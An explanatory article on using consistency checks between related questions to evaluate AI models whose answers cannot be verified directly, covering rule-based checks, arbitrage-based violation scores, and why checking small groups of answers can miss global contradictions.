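# Finding the related questions that an answer must be consistent with

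## What it means for an answer to have to agree with other answers

A consistency check tests an answer by comparing it with the answers to other questions. It is useful when nobody can look up the right answer, because answers that each look reasonable alone can still contradict one another. Software engineers have used this method, called metamorphic testing, since the 1990s. They run a program several times on related inputs and check whether the outputs are consistent. AI safety researchers now apply the method to AI models, and much of the difficulty is in finding the other questions.

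*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) illustrates the idea with football. Suppose a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. Argentina cannot win without surviving the group stage, the tournament's opening round, so the model must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving that round. The question about the group stage is a related question, meaning that its true answer and the true answer to the question under test constrain each other. If the model answers 40% to the related question, at least one of the two figures is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing anything about Argentina's squad. The figures alone don't show whether the model overestimated Argentina's chance of winning the title, underestimated its chance of surviving the group stage, or both.

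Argentina reached the final in July 2026 and lost to Spain, as PBS News reported in *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0* (2026). That result answers both questions but does not show whether 50% was a sensible forecast, because a team with a 50% chance of winning the title fails to win it half the time. A conflict between 50% and 40% would have been visible on the day the model gave its answers.

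### Scalable oversight

Football forecasts can eventually be checked against a result. Much of the work people want from AI models can never be checked this way, or can be checked only too late to be of use in training. *Cognitive Science*, a page from the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell by reading it whether or how it will run. The institute uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) gives an earlier, broader definition that covers any supervision of systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs.

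UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* sorts the proposed methods into two families. The first is adversarial games such as debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. The second is training objectives that need no correct labels. The main example is consistency training, which rewards a model for agreeing with itself. Fluri and colleagues check for answers that an overseer can be confident are wrong, and they see this as a complement to methods that try to extract answers an overseer can trust.

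It is still unclear how much any of this helps in practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that if the techniques work, developers could also use them to push capabilities past the point where people can reliably monitor those capabilities.

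### The definition of a consistency rule

Write *f* for the model and x₁, x₂, … for questions. In Fluri and colleagues' definition, a consistency rule pairs a condition P on questions with a condition Q on answers. Whenever P holds of some questions, Q must hold of their true answers. The model is consistent with the rule if, for every choice of questions,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

A person has to be able to verify P and Q. The true answers have to exist, but nobody has to know them. In the football case, P is "the first event cannot happen without the second" and Q is "the first number is no larger than the second".

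That rule is plain logic for yes-or-no answers, but probabilities take one more step. The chance that a team wins the title is the chance that it survives the group and wins the title, plus the chance that it wins the title without surviving the group. The second chance is zero, so the chance of a title equals the chance of both events together, which cannot exceed the chance of survival. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) covers both cases in its definition, which requires a rule to hold for every way the questions could turn out and for the forecasts of any model that has the uncertainty right.

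A violation is a set of the model's answers that breaks a rule. One violation proves that at least one answer in the set is wrong, but proving that a model never violates a rule is infeasible for most rules. It is easier to measure how many answers must change than to identify which ones. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) translates each answer into a formal commitment and counts how many commitments the model would have to revise before all of them could be true together. Even when the count is one, there may be several answers that could be the wrong one.

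The definition makes two assumptions. The first is that a model has one answer per question, but language models often give slightly different probabilities when asked the same question twice. Paleka and colleagues would not reject a model for giving a candidate a 48% chance in one run and 50% in the next, so they count an inconsistency as a failure only above a threshold. They set the threshold at the size of the error in giving the Republicans and the Democrats a combined 110% chance of winning the US presidency. The second assumption is that the truth does not depend on the answer. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause the run that ruins it, and Fluri and colleagues concede that their framework does not currently handle such forecasts.

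### Kinds of relation

Most of the examples below come from Fluri and colleagues. The Paris example is adapted from *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), which measures whether a model's answer stays the same when the context changes.

| Relation | Example | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Two wordings of the question whether Cavendish bananas will fall below half of banana exports by 2035 | The two probabilities are equal |
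| Negation | Will women make up over half of the US Senate in 2035? Will they make up half or less? | The two probabilities add up to 1 |
| Implication | Is Paris in France? Is France in Europe? Is Paris in a European country? | Yes to the first two requires yes to the third |
| Probability law | How likely is A? B? A given B? B given A? | Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) = Pr(B given A) × Pr(A) |
| Link through facts | What will the men's 100-metre record be in 2028? In 2032? | The later time is no slower |

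In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, one statement entails another if the second is true in every possible world where the first is. The reverse need not hold, so a model can say that Paris is in Europe and deny that it is in France without contradicting itself. A contradiction may also involve more than two answers. "Paris is in France", "France is in Europe" and "Paris is not in Europe" cannot all be true, but any two of them can, so an examiner who compares answers only in pairs will miss the contradiction.

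Under the laws of probability, some answers determine others. If a model gives A a probability of 40%, B 50%, and B given A 90%, then it must give A given B 72% to be consistent. Paleka and colleagues use ten rules of this sort, from simple negation to chains of conditional probabilities.

Links through facts are the least tidy and probably the most common outside test sets. The football rule is, strictly speaking, one of them, because the format of the World Cup, not logic alone, prevents a team from winning the tournament after going out in the first round. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) generates such links in bulk. For a question with a known answer, a language model writes "neighbour" questions about the answer's attributes, about things that must be true if it is correct, and about what separates it from similar wrong answers. If the question is who discovered penicillin, a neighbour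 might ask whether Alexander Fleming was working in London in 1928. A separate copy of the model then answers each neighbour without seeing the reasoning behind it, and the pipeline keeps only the neighbours that this copy answers as expected. This procedure starts from the correct answer. An overseer who doesn't have the correct answer can only start from the one the model proposes, and a failed neighbour might then mean that the model is wrong about penicillin or only that it lacks reliable knowledge of Fleming's career.

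A few rules are based on norms instead of facts. Fluri and colleagues test models' bail decisions against the rule that adding a crime to a suspect's record should never change the decision from refusing bail to granting it. Lawyers may accept this rule even if they disagree about almost every individual case.

### Soundness, completeness and false alarms

Fluri and colleagues call a set of checks sound if every violation it finds is a real error, and complete to the extent that it catches the errors there are. They aim for soundness and accept that their checks will miss some errors.

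Soundness depends on the related questions being well formed, because an ambiguous or badly built question can produce an apparent violation that is a false alarm. In the banana example, the paper's first wording asks about the share of Cavendish bananas in "global exports" "by 2035", and the second asks about their share in "worldwide banana exports" "before 2035". Most readers will take these as the same question, but a very literal model might give two different answers that could both be right. Fluri and colleagues checked their machine-written paraphrases by hand and still allow that some unsound ones may remain.

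Incompleteness is harder to see because the answers pass the checks. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the equivalence and negation checks, and it would also pass the football rule. It fails a check on conditional probability, which requires the chance of A times the chance of B given A to equal the chance of both, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Adding kinds of checks therefore makes the set somewhat more complete, but no finite list of simple checks is fully complete, and Fluri and colleagues warn against trusting a model absolutely just because it passes them.

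Soundness and completeness swap meanings in interactive proofs, the branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. There, soundness limits the chance that a false claim passes, and completeness means that true claims pass. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses soundness in this way. Its overseer accepts an answer only when checks pass, and each check has a bounded chance of passing a false claim. The bound has to hold whatever course the conversation may take, since the model's answers can affect which questions come next. Fluri and colleagues' checks have no such bound. Their soundness keeps a correct model from being wrongly flagged, but it does nothing to stop a false answer that is consistent with the related answers.

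### The search problem

In general, a model has to discover for itself which questions bear on its answer, because it isn't given them. The UK AI Security Institute describes this difficulty under the heading "Consistency over large problem spaces" in *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, part of the research agenda for the Alignment Project, a funding programme it launched in July 2025. Consistency training already gives a strong signal on short problems, where each question has obvious variants. For example, anyone who accepts that every square is a rectangle must also accept the contrapositive, that whatever is not a rectangle is not a square. As evidence of the strong signal, the institute cites internal coherence maximization, a 2025 method by Wen and colleagues that looks for labels that predict one another and do not contradict one another.

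The agenda mentions advice on experimental design as the sort of task where this would matter, because feedback comes only after someone has run the experiment. Suppose a model recommends a drug trial with 200 patients in two equal groups. Rewording the question tests very little. It is more useful to ask how large an effect the model predicts. By a common rule of thumb, the number of patients needed in each group is about 16 divided by the square of the expected effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.4 requires 100 patients per group, which fits the recommendation. An effect of 0.2 requires 400 per group, so predicting 0.2 would appear inconsistent with recommending 200 patients in all, though there may be a good reason, such as a fixed budget, which would make this a false alarm. Coming up with the question about effect size requires knowing how trials work, because no transformation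 of the original sentence produces it.

The institute adds that nobody knows whether, in practice, checking every set of questions up to some fixed size is enough to ensure global consistency, meaning that all the answers a model would give can be true together. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* that checking pairs is not enough in the worst case, so the open question is how real models behave on real questions. Checking larger sets soon takes far more computation, since a thousand questions contain about half a million pairs and 166 million triples. The agenda lists the whole problem among questions on which the institute knows of no prior work. It suggests looking for ideas in active learning, which studies how to pick the most informative question to ask next, and in adversarial games, where an opponent has a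 reason to pick the most damaging one.

Finding a related question involves three tasks. First, the examiner, the person or model asking the questions, has to generate candidates. This is nearly mechanical when someone has written down a rule in advance. For example, Paleka and colleagues have a language model negate each forecasting question or combine two questions into one. The trial example has no such template.

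The examiner also has to judge whether a candidate question is truly related, and mistakes here produce false alarms. Paleka and colleagues use another language-model call to check every generated set and reject bad ones, such as a set with a supposed negation whose details do not exactly negate the original. Automation in forecasting has not gone much further. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reconciles conflicting forecasts after a model has made them. It takes the relations between events as given, handles three types of them, and leaves training a model to identify related events for future work.

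The choice of questions also matters, because a valid relation can still be a waste of a query. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking what SpaceX will be worth by 2030 given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. To avoid such pairings, they had a language model score 2,000 combinations for relevance and kept the top 200 for each check. Cost also forces a choice among good questions. They put 500 sets of questions per check to most of the models they tested, but only 50 to o1-preview, OpenAI's expensive reasoning model of the time, so any contradictions in the other 450 went undetected.

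## Related questions written from fixed rules

The simplest way to get related questions is to write a consistency rule once and apply it to every question. Paleka and colleagues trace the idea to a 1998 technical report on metamorphic testing by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu. For example, someone testing a program that computes sines can subtract any angle from 180 degrees to get a second angle, and the program must return the same value for both.

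When testing a language model, the tester transforms a question instead of an angle, and a sentence is harder to transform exactly than a number.

### How a rule turns one question into several

The forecasting questions that Paleka and colleagues used include P, whether the United States will pass a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, and Q, whether Canada will adopt a nationwide AI policy before 2028. An examiner can write the opposite of P or paraphrase it. The examiner can also combine P and Q into new questions, and the laws of probability limit the answer to each. Suppose a forecaster puts P at 30% and Q at 60%.

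| Rule | Related question | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will P fail to happen? | 70% |
| Conjunction | Will both happen? | Anything from 0% to 30% |
| Disjunction | Will at least one happen? | Anything from 60% to 90% |
| Conjunction with disjunction | Both of the two questions above | They add up to 90%, so 20% for both events requires 70% for at least one |
| Conditional probability | How likely is Q if P happens? | Two-thirds, if the forecaster gave 20% for both events |
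| Expected evidence | How likely is P if Q happens? If Q doesn't happen? | The two answers, weighted 60 to 40, average 30% |

By themselves, the conjunction and disjunction rules permit many wrong answers. The permitted range narrows as the forecaster commits to more answers.

A rule about time applies to a single question. Fluri and colleagues take a quantity that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest, and ask for its value in several years. The forecasts for that number must not fall from one year to the next.

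Writing a new question from a rule is often less mechanical than the rule itself. Forecasting questions come with detailed criteria for what counts as a yes, and a combined question such as "both P and Q" needs its own. Paleka and colleagues found that only the newest language models of 2024 could write these combined criteria. They could have instead shown the forecaster the two original questions and named the logical operation, but they worried that this unnatural format would change how models answer.

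Paraphrasing has no formula. In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give a language model four techniques, such as swapping in synonyms or changing the sentence structure, with an example of each. One example starts from a question about whether someone wanted to go to the store but was too busy, and the paraphrase assumes that the person was busy. Small slips like this cause false alarms. Raj and colleagues also use a set of questions that look alike but have different answers. For example, *The Simpsons* first aired on 19 April 1987 as a short within another show, and on 17 December 1989 as a half-hour programme, so a paraphrase that dropped "half-hour" could make a correct model look inconsistent.

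### Forecasts and bail decisions in 2023

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI has long since replaced both models, so the results are out of date, but the design is still a clear example of the method. They expanded 380 forecasting questions into 1,220 variants using four rules. Each rule had its own violation score from 0 to 1, and they called a violation strong if it scored above 0.2.

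| Rule | Questions | Violation score | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175, each with its opposite | Gap between Pr(A) and 1 − Pr(not A) | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104, each with three rewordings | Largest gap between any two wordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50, each asked for five years | (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between years and forecasts | 42.0% | 16.0% |
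| Bayes' rule | 51 sets of four | Square root of the gap between Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) and Pr(B given A) × Pr(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on three of the rules but only a little better on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues took this to suggest that more complex checks could keep exposing failures even as models improve. That may be right, but scores for different rules are not comparable. Because of the square root, a gap of just 0.04 between the two products counts as a strong violation of Bayes' rule, while two paraphrases must differ by more than 0.2 to count as one. The monotonicity score is also lenient. If a model puts two neighbouring years out of five in the wrong order, ρ is 0.9 and the score is only 0.05.

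Fluri and colleagues tested how many of the violations came from random variation by asking the identical question four times instead of paraphrasing it. Random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations they had found with paraphrases.

Fluri and colleagues also tested bail decisions, under the rule that a worse criminal record should never help the suspect. They took the records of 1,560 real suspects from data collected by the news organisation ProPublica. For each suspect they wrote ten altered records, by switching the arrest charge between a misdemeanour and a felony or by changing the number of earlier crimes. In 78 of the 1,560 cases (5%), GPT-3.5 Turbo denied bail on the original record and approved it on a worse one. They think the rate was this low because each record contains only a few features, so the model could apply a simple rule of its own. Such a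 rule could be bad and still pass this test, since a model that denied bail to everybody would have had no violations.

### Scoring a violation by the profit it allows

Four different scores give no sensible way to add up a model's violations or to tell which rule it breaks most. Paleka and colleagues solved this by measuring violations of every rule in money. They treat the forecaster's probabilities as prices in a betting market and ask how much an arbitrageur, a trader who exploits mismatched prices, could be certain of winning.

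In their market, a trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p gains ln p − ln p₀ dollars if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − p₀) dollars if it doesn't. Suppose the forecaster gives a question 70% and a paraphrase of it 40%. The arbitrageur moves both prices to a single value p and makes

- 2 ln p − ln 0.7 − ln 0.4 if the event happens,
- 2 ln(1 − p) − ln 0.3 − ln 0.6 if it doesn't.

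Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is greatest where they are equal. This happens at p ≈ 0.555, where the arbitrageur wins about 9.5 cents either way, so the violation score is 0.095. If the forecaster had given both wordings the same probability, the score would have been zero.

The arbitrage score also gives more weight to errors near certainty. If one forecaster gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, and another gives them 89% and 1%, both totals are ten points away from 100%, and the 2023 negation score is the same for both. The arbitrage score is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second, which seems right, since a 1% chance is very different from an 11% chance.

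Paleka and colleagues drew their base questions from prediction websites and recent news articles, so that they also knew the outcomes. They asked the forecaster each related question separately. On the questions from prediction websites, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the paraphrase checks and 24% of the conjunction checks. GPT-4's failure rates the year before were lower, but they were measured against a looser standard. In the o1-mini test, a ten-point discrepancy around 50% was enough to fail.

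Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, extended the idea from one rule at a time to a whole set of questions. They divided a stock's possible returns on the next trading day into four ranges and asked 15 models for the probability of every combination of ranges, which made 14 questions. A standard optimisation method then found the most profitable bets against all 14 answers at once, so nobody had to decide which rules to check. In one case, a model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges and 81.67% to the two combined. An arbitrageur who splits one dollar's worth of bets equally between these three answers is guaranteed a profit of about 1.1 cents. This profit corresponds to the change needed to make the answers consistent, which is 1.1 percentage points in the right direction for each.

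Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence when they asked more entangled questions. The average profit rose when they added questions about two stocks jointly, and rose again when they added questions that linked several days. Irrelevant details in the prompt increased the profit by as much as ten times, so a low profit under one prompt is weak evidence of how the model will behave under another.

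### How far consistency goes with accuracy

If consistent forecasters were also accurate, an overseer could rank models by consistency years before any outcome was known. Paleka and colleagues compared their consistency scores with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Across about a dozen forecasters, the combined arbitrage score had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on questions from prediction websites and 0.49 on questions from the news. A second consistency score, based on statistical noise, had correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

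The correlation varied a lot between rules. On the website questions, it was 0.92 for conditional probability, 0.60 for negation and only 0.14 for disjunction. On the news questions, the correlation for negation was −0.36, meaning that forecasters with fewer negation violations tended to be less accurate. With so few forecasters, some of this variation is surely due to chance.

Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between incoherence and inaccuracy across their 15 models. The models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. The most incoherent model lost about 100 times as much to the arbitrageur as the least incoherent one, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

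None of this shows that making a model more consistent would make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues point out that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which would produce a correlation even if neither caused the other. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme case of a forecaster who is perfectly coherent but certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Something milder may already be happening. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) concludes that part of the apparent growth in coherence in larger models is growing confidence in degenerate answers, and that its arbitrage measure cannot distinguish that confidence from coherence.

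### Whether a repair under one rule helps with the others

Nobody can train or test a model against every rule. Rule-based checks would be much more powerful if learning to obey a few rules made a model more consistent in general, but so far the evidence mostly suggests that it doesn't.

Fluri and colleagues tried to reduce violations with a prompt that told the model to write out the opposite of each question first and then answer the two together. GPT-4's rate of strong negation violations fell from 10.9% (19 of 175 questions) to 2.9% (5 of 175). Its rate rose from 12.5% (13 of 104) to 17.3% (18 of 104) for paraphrases, and from 58.8% (30 of 51) to 68.6% (35 of 51) for Bayes' rule. The improvement on negation is clear. The two increases are five questions each, which is too few to show that the prompt did harm, but there is no sign that it helped with paraphrases or Bayes' rule. A second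 prompt asked the model to reduce every question to a standard wording before answering. It didn't help even with paraphrases, partly because the model didn't arrive at the same standard wording each time.

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its own forecasts to make them more consistent. ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, writes the related questions for a chosen rule, gets a forecast for each from an ordinary model, and returns the price at which the arbitrageur's profit would be greatest. In the example above, it would answer 55.5% instead of 70% or 40%. This doesn't guarantee consistency. If a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to its paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, the system answers about 55% to the first and about 65% to the second, because each answer averages over a different pair. Repeating the procedure on its own output narrows the gap,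 but with pairs of questions, each extra level doubles the number of forecasts needed.

With GPT-4o mini as the ordinary model, the system became more consistent on the rules it was repairing, and improved most on negation. One version repaired negation and paraphrase together and improved on both. But Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable improvement on other rules, and none in accuracy. They tried only three of the ten rules because of the cost, so repairing many rules at once might still do better.

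Results from training are similar. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports results for a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the questions from Paleka and colleagues before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting. Arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall and by 75% for conjunction, but rose by 46% for negation. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* reports the effect of training directly against the arbitrageur. The median negation violation was 0.282 in an untreated comparison model, 0.118 with a penalty for inaccurate probabilities alone, and 0.0015 when a penalty for the arbitrageur's profit was added. So training can nearly eliminate violations of a rule that is known in advance.

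A model can also learn to satisfy a consistency rule in a way that makes its answers useless. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) covers models that judge whether something complies with a set of rules. The verdict on the whole set should agree with the verdicts on the individual rules. Training made Qwen3-8B much more consistent on new scenarios, but afterwards it almost always answered yes when asked about the whole set. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, became more consistent without defaulting to yes.

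Improvement seems to carry over when the rule stays the same and only the subject changes. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, studied the rule that a model should endorse its own answers. ChatGPT had broken this rule in September 2023 by answering 15 to "what is 7+8" and then rejecting "7+8=15" as false. Li and colleagues trained a model on only those cases in which its answer and its later judgement agreed. To prevent it from passing by approving everything, they sometimes asked it for a wrong answer, which it then had to reject. Training on one set of trivia questions raised the model's consistency on a different set from 71% to 86%. Raj and colleagues likewise found that training for consistency under paraphrase carried over to sets of questions not used in training. An examiner can therefore expect some improvement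 from training on a rule, but should keep other rules back for testing.

### Where models stand in 2026

In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) used fixed logical rules to rewrite each of 350 simple questions in four ways, such as with a double negation or in the passive voice. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it got the original and all four reformulations right in only 60.3% of cases. The passive voice caused few failures. Most came from double negation and from the contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

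When Gu and Chen let the model reason at length before answering, the 60.3% rose to 85.4%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% overall with or without reasoning, but reasoning raised its consistency on nested negations from 50% to 94% and lowered it on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. The drop occurred because the model began to answer "cannot be determined" to questions that have a definite answer.

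The best models have improved since those tests in April 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in the autumn on tasks that people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture. They wrote 136 original tasks and three close variants of each, with names, word order or visual details changed, and gave every version to every model six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They then estimated how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row. On that measure the five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

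Much of the drop occurs because small error rates add up over sixteen attempts. Among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the groups with any error had errors in just one of the four versions, and failing one version was a weak predictor of failing the others. Different models often failed the same version, though. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version and mostly got the other three right. The choice of version therefore matters a great deal to an examiner. If a model gets one version out of four wrong, an examiner who asks only two, picked at random, will miss the error half the time.

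Kelly and colleagues marked the answers against a key, and some of their variants have different correct answers, so they measured reliability rather than strict consistency. They also kept only tasks and variants that at least one earlier model had failed, so everyday questions should produce fewer errors. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Longer reasoning did little to reduce those errors, but it raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the sixteen-answer measure from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks. Rewording a text question is becoming a weaker test of the best models, so examiners will need related questions that differ in more than wording.

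### Relations nobody has written down

People have been adding to the stock of rules by hand. *LLMORPH* (2026), an open-source testing tool, implements 36 of the 191 metamorphic relations its developers have collected for language tasks. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni ran about 560,000 tests on three models with 36 relations. Tests are easy to run once a rule is in place, but finding the rule has always been slow.

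Language models now do some of this work. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes systems that extract relations from user manuals, requirements documents, tax law, source code and existing tests. One system worked on a program for thermal-hydraulic (heat and fluid flow) safety design, for which experts had identified 44 relations. With expert feedback and instructions to check its own proposals, the language model found all 44 and another 24. In other studies, many of the proposed relations sounded plausible but were vague or wrong. Zheng and colleagues warn of a "validity bottleneck", in which the main difficulty may shift from writing relations to telling which of the machine's relations are true. A bad relation is worse than a bad question because it produces false alarms every time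 someone uses it.

Another system in the survey, Drowzee, takes facts from sources such as Wikipedia and combines them using fixed inference rules to produce new questions with known answers. These questions can cover links between facts that no paraphrase would, as long as the facts are in Drowzee's database.

All these systems start from an existing description of how the subject works. For the drug trial in the previous section, an examiner who knows the formula for sample size can add it as a rule. But the next recommendation may be about the dose or the choice of patients, where that formula doesn't help. A set of rules that covered expert advice would have to include much of what the experts know.

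Paleka and colleagues wrote out their combined questions in full partly with this problem in mind. They suggest that later systems could drop fixed logical operations and instead ask an advanced language model whether a set of forecasts makes sense together. The examiner would no longer need a list of rules, but any reported inconsistency would depend on another model's judgement, whereas today anyone can check it by redoing the arithmetic.

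## Why a fixed number of checks can miss a contradiction

Most of the rules in the previous section apply to two, three or four answers at a time. An examiner who applied all of these rules correctly could still miss a contradiction that appears only when five or more answers are considered together.

### Local and global consistency

A set of answers is locally consistent up to size k if, for every group of at most k answers, some possible state of the world makes the whole group true. The set is globally consistent if a single state makes all the answers true. Global consistency implies local consistency at every size, because a state that makes all the answers true also makes every group of them true. Local consistency up to a fixed size does not guarantee global consistency, because different groups may need different states.

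Suppose a model compares the heights of n people. It answers that A₁ is taller than A₂, A₂ is taller than A₃, and so on down to Aₙ, and then that Aₙ is taller than A₁. These answers can't all be true, since A₁ would have to be taller than A₁. But if you remove any one answer, the rest can all be true because they rank the people from tallest to shortest. An examiner who checks every group of up to n − 1 answers will therefore find nothing wrong.

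Further questions can shrink this contradiction. With 1,000 people in the loop, the examiner can ask whether A₁ is taller than A₅₀₁. If the model answers yes, A₁ and the people from A₅₀₁ to A₁₀₀₀ form a loop of 501. If it answers that A₅₀₁ is taller, the people from A₁ to A₅₀₁ form a loop of the same size. Ten such questions reduce the loop to three people. The number of answers in the smallest contradiction therefore depends on what the examiner has asked. However, the examiner can use this shortcut only after noticing the loop.

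As with the three statements about Paris, comparing pairs can miss a contradiction among forecasts. Suppose only two parties can win states in the 2028 US presidential election, and a model is certain that Pennsylvania and Michigan will go to different parties, as will Michigan and Wisconsin, and Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Any two of these forecasts can be right, but not all three, because at least two of the three states must go to the same party. Forecasts that are less than certain can also contradict each other. At most two of the three pairs can differ, so the three probabilities can total at most 200%. If the model gives each pair a 70% chance of differing, the total is 210%, which is impossible, even though any two of those forecasts are consistent.

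Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024), in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, tested a triple of this kind on two versions of ChatGPT. The statements were that the Earth is flat, that the Earth has a blue sky, and that flat planets have red skies. They gave the model two statements at a time and asked it to rate their consistency from 0 to 10. No two statements contradict each other, but the model sometimes gave a lower rating to the pair "flat planets have red skies" and "the Earth is flat". One of GPT-4's explanations included the point that together they might imply a red sky on Earth. Presumably it rated the pair lower because it had learned in training that the sky is blue, which is the missing third statement. A judge with background knowledge can sometimes catch a contradiction from part of the evidence, but this won't help on a subject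 that is new to the judge.

Contradictions that pairwise checks miss also occur in real data. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, examined 45 public networks of linked ontologies. An ontology is a catalogue of the concepts in a field, and a link marks entries in two catalogues as the same thing. In 23 of the networks, a chain of links joined two entries that one catalogue lists as different things, and no comparison of two catalogues could reveal it. Heng also had AI agents merge catalogues when each agent could see only part of the data. Nine of the 40 merges contained a hidden contradiction of this kind. A pairwise check caught none of them, while a check of the whole network removed all nine. These contradictions arose between separate catalogues and agents, so they don't settle UK AISI's open question about the answers of a single model.

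### Contradictions that involve every answer

Suppose 101 people attended a meeting, and a model answers that each of them shook an odd number of hands. Every handshake involves two people, so the 101 counts must add up to an even number. But 101 odd numbers add up to an odd number, so at least one answer is wrong. Any 100 of the answers can still be true together, because those 100 people could have paired off and shaken hands once while the last person shook none. Changing any one answer from odd to even removes the contradiction, so the answers don't show which one is wrong.

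Heng uses a general version of this puzzle to prove that no fixed group size is enough. Draw a connected network, with a point for each person and a line between any two people who might have shaken hands. Let xₑ be 1 if the handshake on line e took place and 0 if it didn't. Each answer is then an equation about one point v:

(sum of xₑ over the lines that meet at v) = cᵥ, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

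Adding up all the equations counts every line twice, so the left side comes to 0. If an odd number of the cᵥ are 1, the right side comes to 1 and the system has no solution, but every smaller group of equations does have a solution. For the same puzzle on a grid, *On bounded depth proofs for Tseitin formulas on the grid; revisited* (2022) notes that dropping the equation at a single point leaves a system with many solutions. An examiner who checks groups of k equations will therefore miss the contradiction in any such network with more than k points.

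Such a contradiction can arise by chance. Take n unknowns, each 0 or 1, and m equations, each requiring the sum of three randomly chosen unknowns to be odd or even, also chosen at random. Any given assignment of values satisfies each equation with probability one half, so the expected number of assignments that satisfy all of them is 2ⁿ × 2⁻ᵐ. With twice as many equations as unknowns, this is 2⁻ⁿ, so a large system almost certainly has no solution. *The Satisfiability Threshold for k-XORSAT* (Pittel and Sorkin, 2012) shows that random systems in which every unknown appears in at least two equations change abruptly from almost surely solvable to almost surely unsolvable as the number of equations passes the number of unknowns.

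Checking small groups of the equations doesn't reveal the contradiction. In a smallest unsolvable group, adding the equations must cancel every unknown and leave 0 = 1, so each unknown appears at least twice. Such a group of s equations therefore contains at most 1.5s different unknowns. Equations drawn at random from a large pool rarely overlap that much, and *Satisfiability thresholds beyond k-XORSAT* (2011) concludes that large random systems almost surely have no unsolvable group of bounded size.

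Counting the possible groups gives a stronger result. In a system of n unknowns and 2n equations, the expected number of groups of s equations that overlap enough to allow a contradiction is at most about (2,000 s/n)^(s/2). For a million unknowns, the expected numbers for all group sizes up to 400 add up to less than 0.01. So there is a better than 99% chance that every group of up to 400 equations has a solution, even though the whole system has none. The safe group size grows in proportion to the system, so the smallest contradiction involves at least a constant fraction of the equations.

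Someone who looks at all the answers at once may still easily find a contradiction that involves every answer. In the handshake puzzle, they only need to count the people with odd totals, and a computer can solve a system of parity equations by ordinary elimination. But these methods need the answers in the form of equations, and answers about medicine or experimental design aren't in that form.

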